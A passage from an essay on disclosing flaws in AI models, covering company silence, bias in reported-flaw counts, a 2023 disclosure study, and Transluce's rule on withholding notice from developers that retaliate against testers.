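Other reasons are less respectable. A company that expects copyright suits has a motive to stop people from collecting examples of copied images. Lawyers may also advise staff not to confirm a flaw in writing, because an injured user could later use the message to show that the company knew about it. A company that takes a report seriously might therefore say nothing to the person who sent it. A neutral reply that confirms receipt and gives a date for the next update could reduce the damage.

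Openness also makes a company look worse for a while. Suppose outsiders could find 100 flaws in each of two companies' models. The open company receives 60 reports and publishes them, while testers avoid the hostile company and send it 5. Ranking the two by reported flaws would make the hostile company's model look 12 times as safe. Nobody could correct the ranking from the data, because unreported flaws don't appear in any database.

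For the same reason, nobody can say how many more flaws would come to light if a hostile company became open. Companies that welcome reports tend to differ in other ways, such as having more security staff or products that are easier to fix. In the 2017 permission study, companies with a published disclosure policy gave permission more often than companies without one, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

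van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2023), in *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, got closer to a fair comparison by reporting the same email flaw to many public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The law required all of them to respond. Those with a disclosure policy responded more often and fixed the flaw more often, yet even among them half of the reports were still unanswered and unsolved after 90 days. A policy probably helps, but some of its apparent benefit may come from the kind of organization that bothers to write one. A policy that nobody has the time to carry out will disappoint finders in much the same way as having none.

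A fairer test for AI would send equivalent reports to several developers, some from a famous laboratory and some from unknown testers, and record the replies, fixes and bans. The 2017 study did something similar with requests for permission. The organizers would need real flaws in each model, at least 30 reports from each kind of tester, and a way to avoid wasting the time of overloaded teams. With only ten reports from each, a gap as large as the one between academics and independents in 2017 would mean about four good responses for one group and one for the other, which could easily be chance.

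### Transluce's rule on uncooperative developers

Researchers can also respond to hostility by withholding advance notice. Transluce's disclosure policy includes an exception that lets it give a developer no advance notice if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy offering safe harbor, or has shown "a pattern of retaliating against security researchers or evaluators".

Transluce isn't obliged to use the exception, and a company that bans someone by mistake and promptly restores the account should still get notice, because the exception requires a "pattern" of retaliation. The retaliation doesn't have to be against Transluce, so a developer that threatens an unknown tester could lose advance notice from a much better-known organization. This gives the developer a reason to treat the tester well, even though she has little bargaining power on her own.

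The rule also protects Transluce, because a private report gives a litigious company time to ask a judge to stop publication, as Boston's transit authority did.

The drawback is that the exception mainly affects security vulnerabilities, where notice is most valuable to the public. It changes little for behavioral flaws, because Transluce doesn't promise notice for those anyway. If a developer sued someone and Transluce responded by publishing in full a universal jailbreak that could help someone make a weapon, the public would suffer for the developer's conduct.

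Transluce can avoid this by publishing the finding immediately and keeping the prompts private, which its policy allows. The developer would lose the chance to prepare its response, but attackers wouldn't learn the method. Transluce could also send the prompts through CERT/CC, so the developer could start on a fix without having a say in the publication date.

The rule doesn't specify what a reasonable safe harbor must cover. Anthropic's safe harbor excludes the content of its models' answers, so on a strict reading Transluce could decline to notify Anthropic of a jailbreak. On a loose reading, almost any company with a standard security policy would qualify, including one that bans people for testing its model.

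Transluce wrote its policy to meet the AEF-1 standard, which requires independent AI evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy. AEF-1 doesn't require other evaluators to copy the exception, but if several did, a developer that retaliated against one of them might stop receiving notice from all of them. The evaluators would need to agree on what counts as retaliation. They could publish a list of developers that don't qualify for notice, with the reason for each, so that developers would know what to change to receive notice again.
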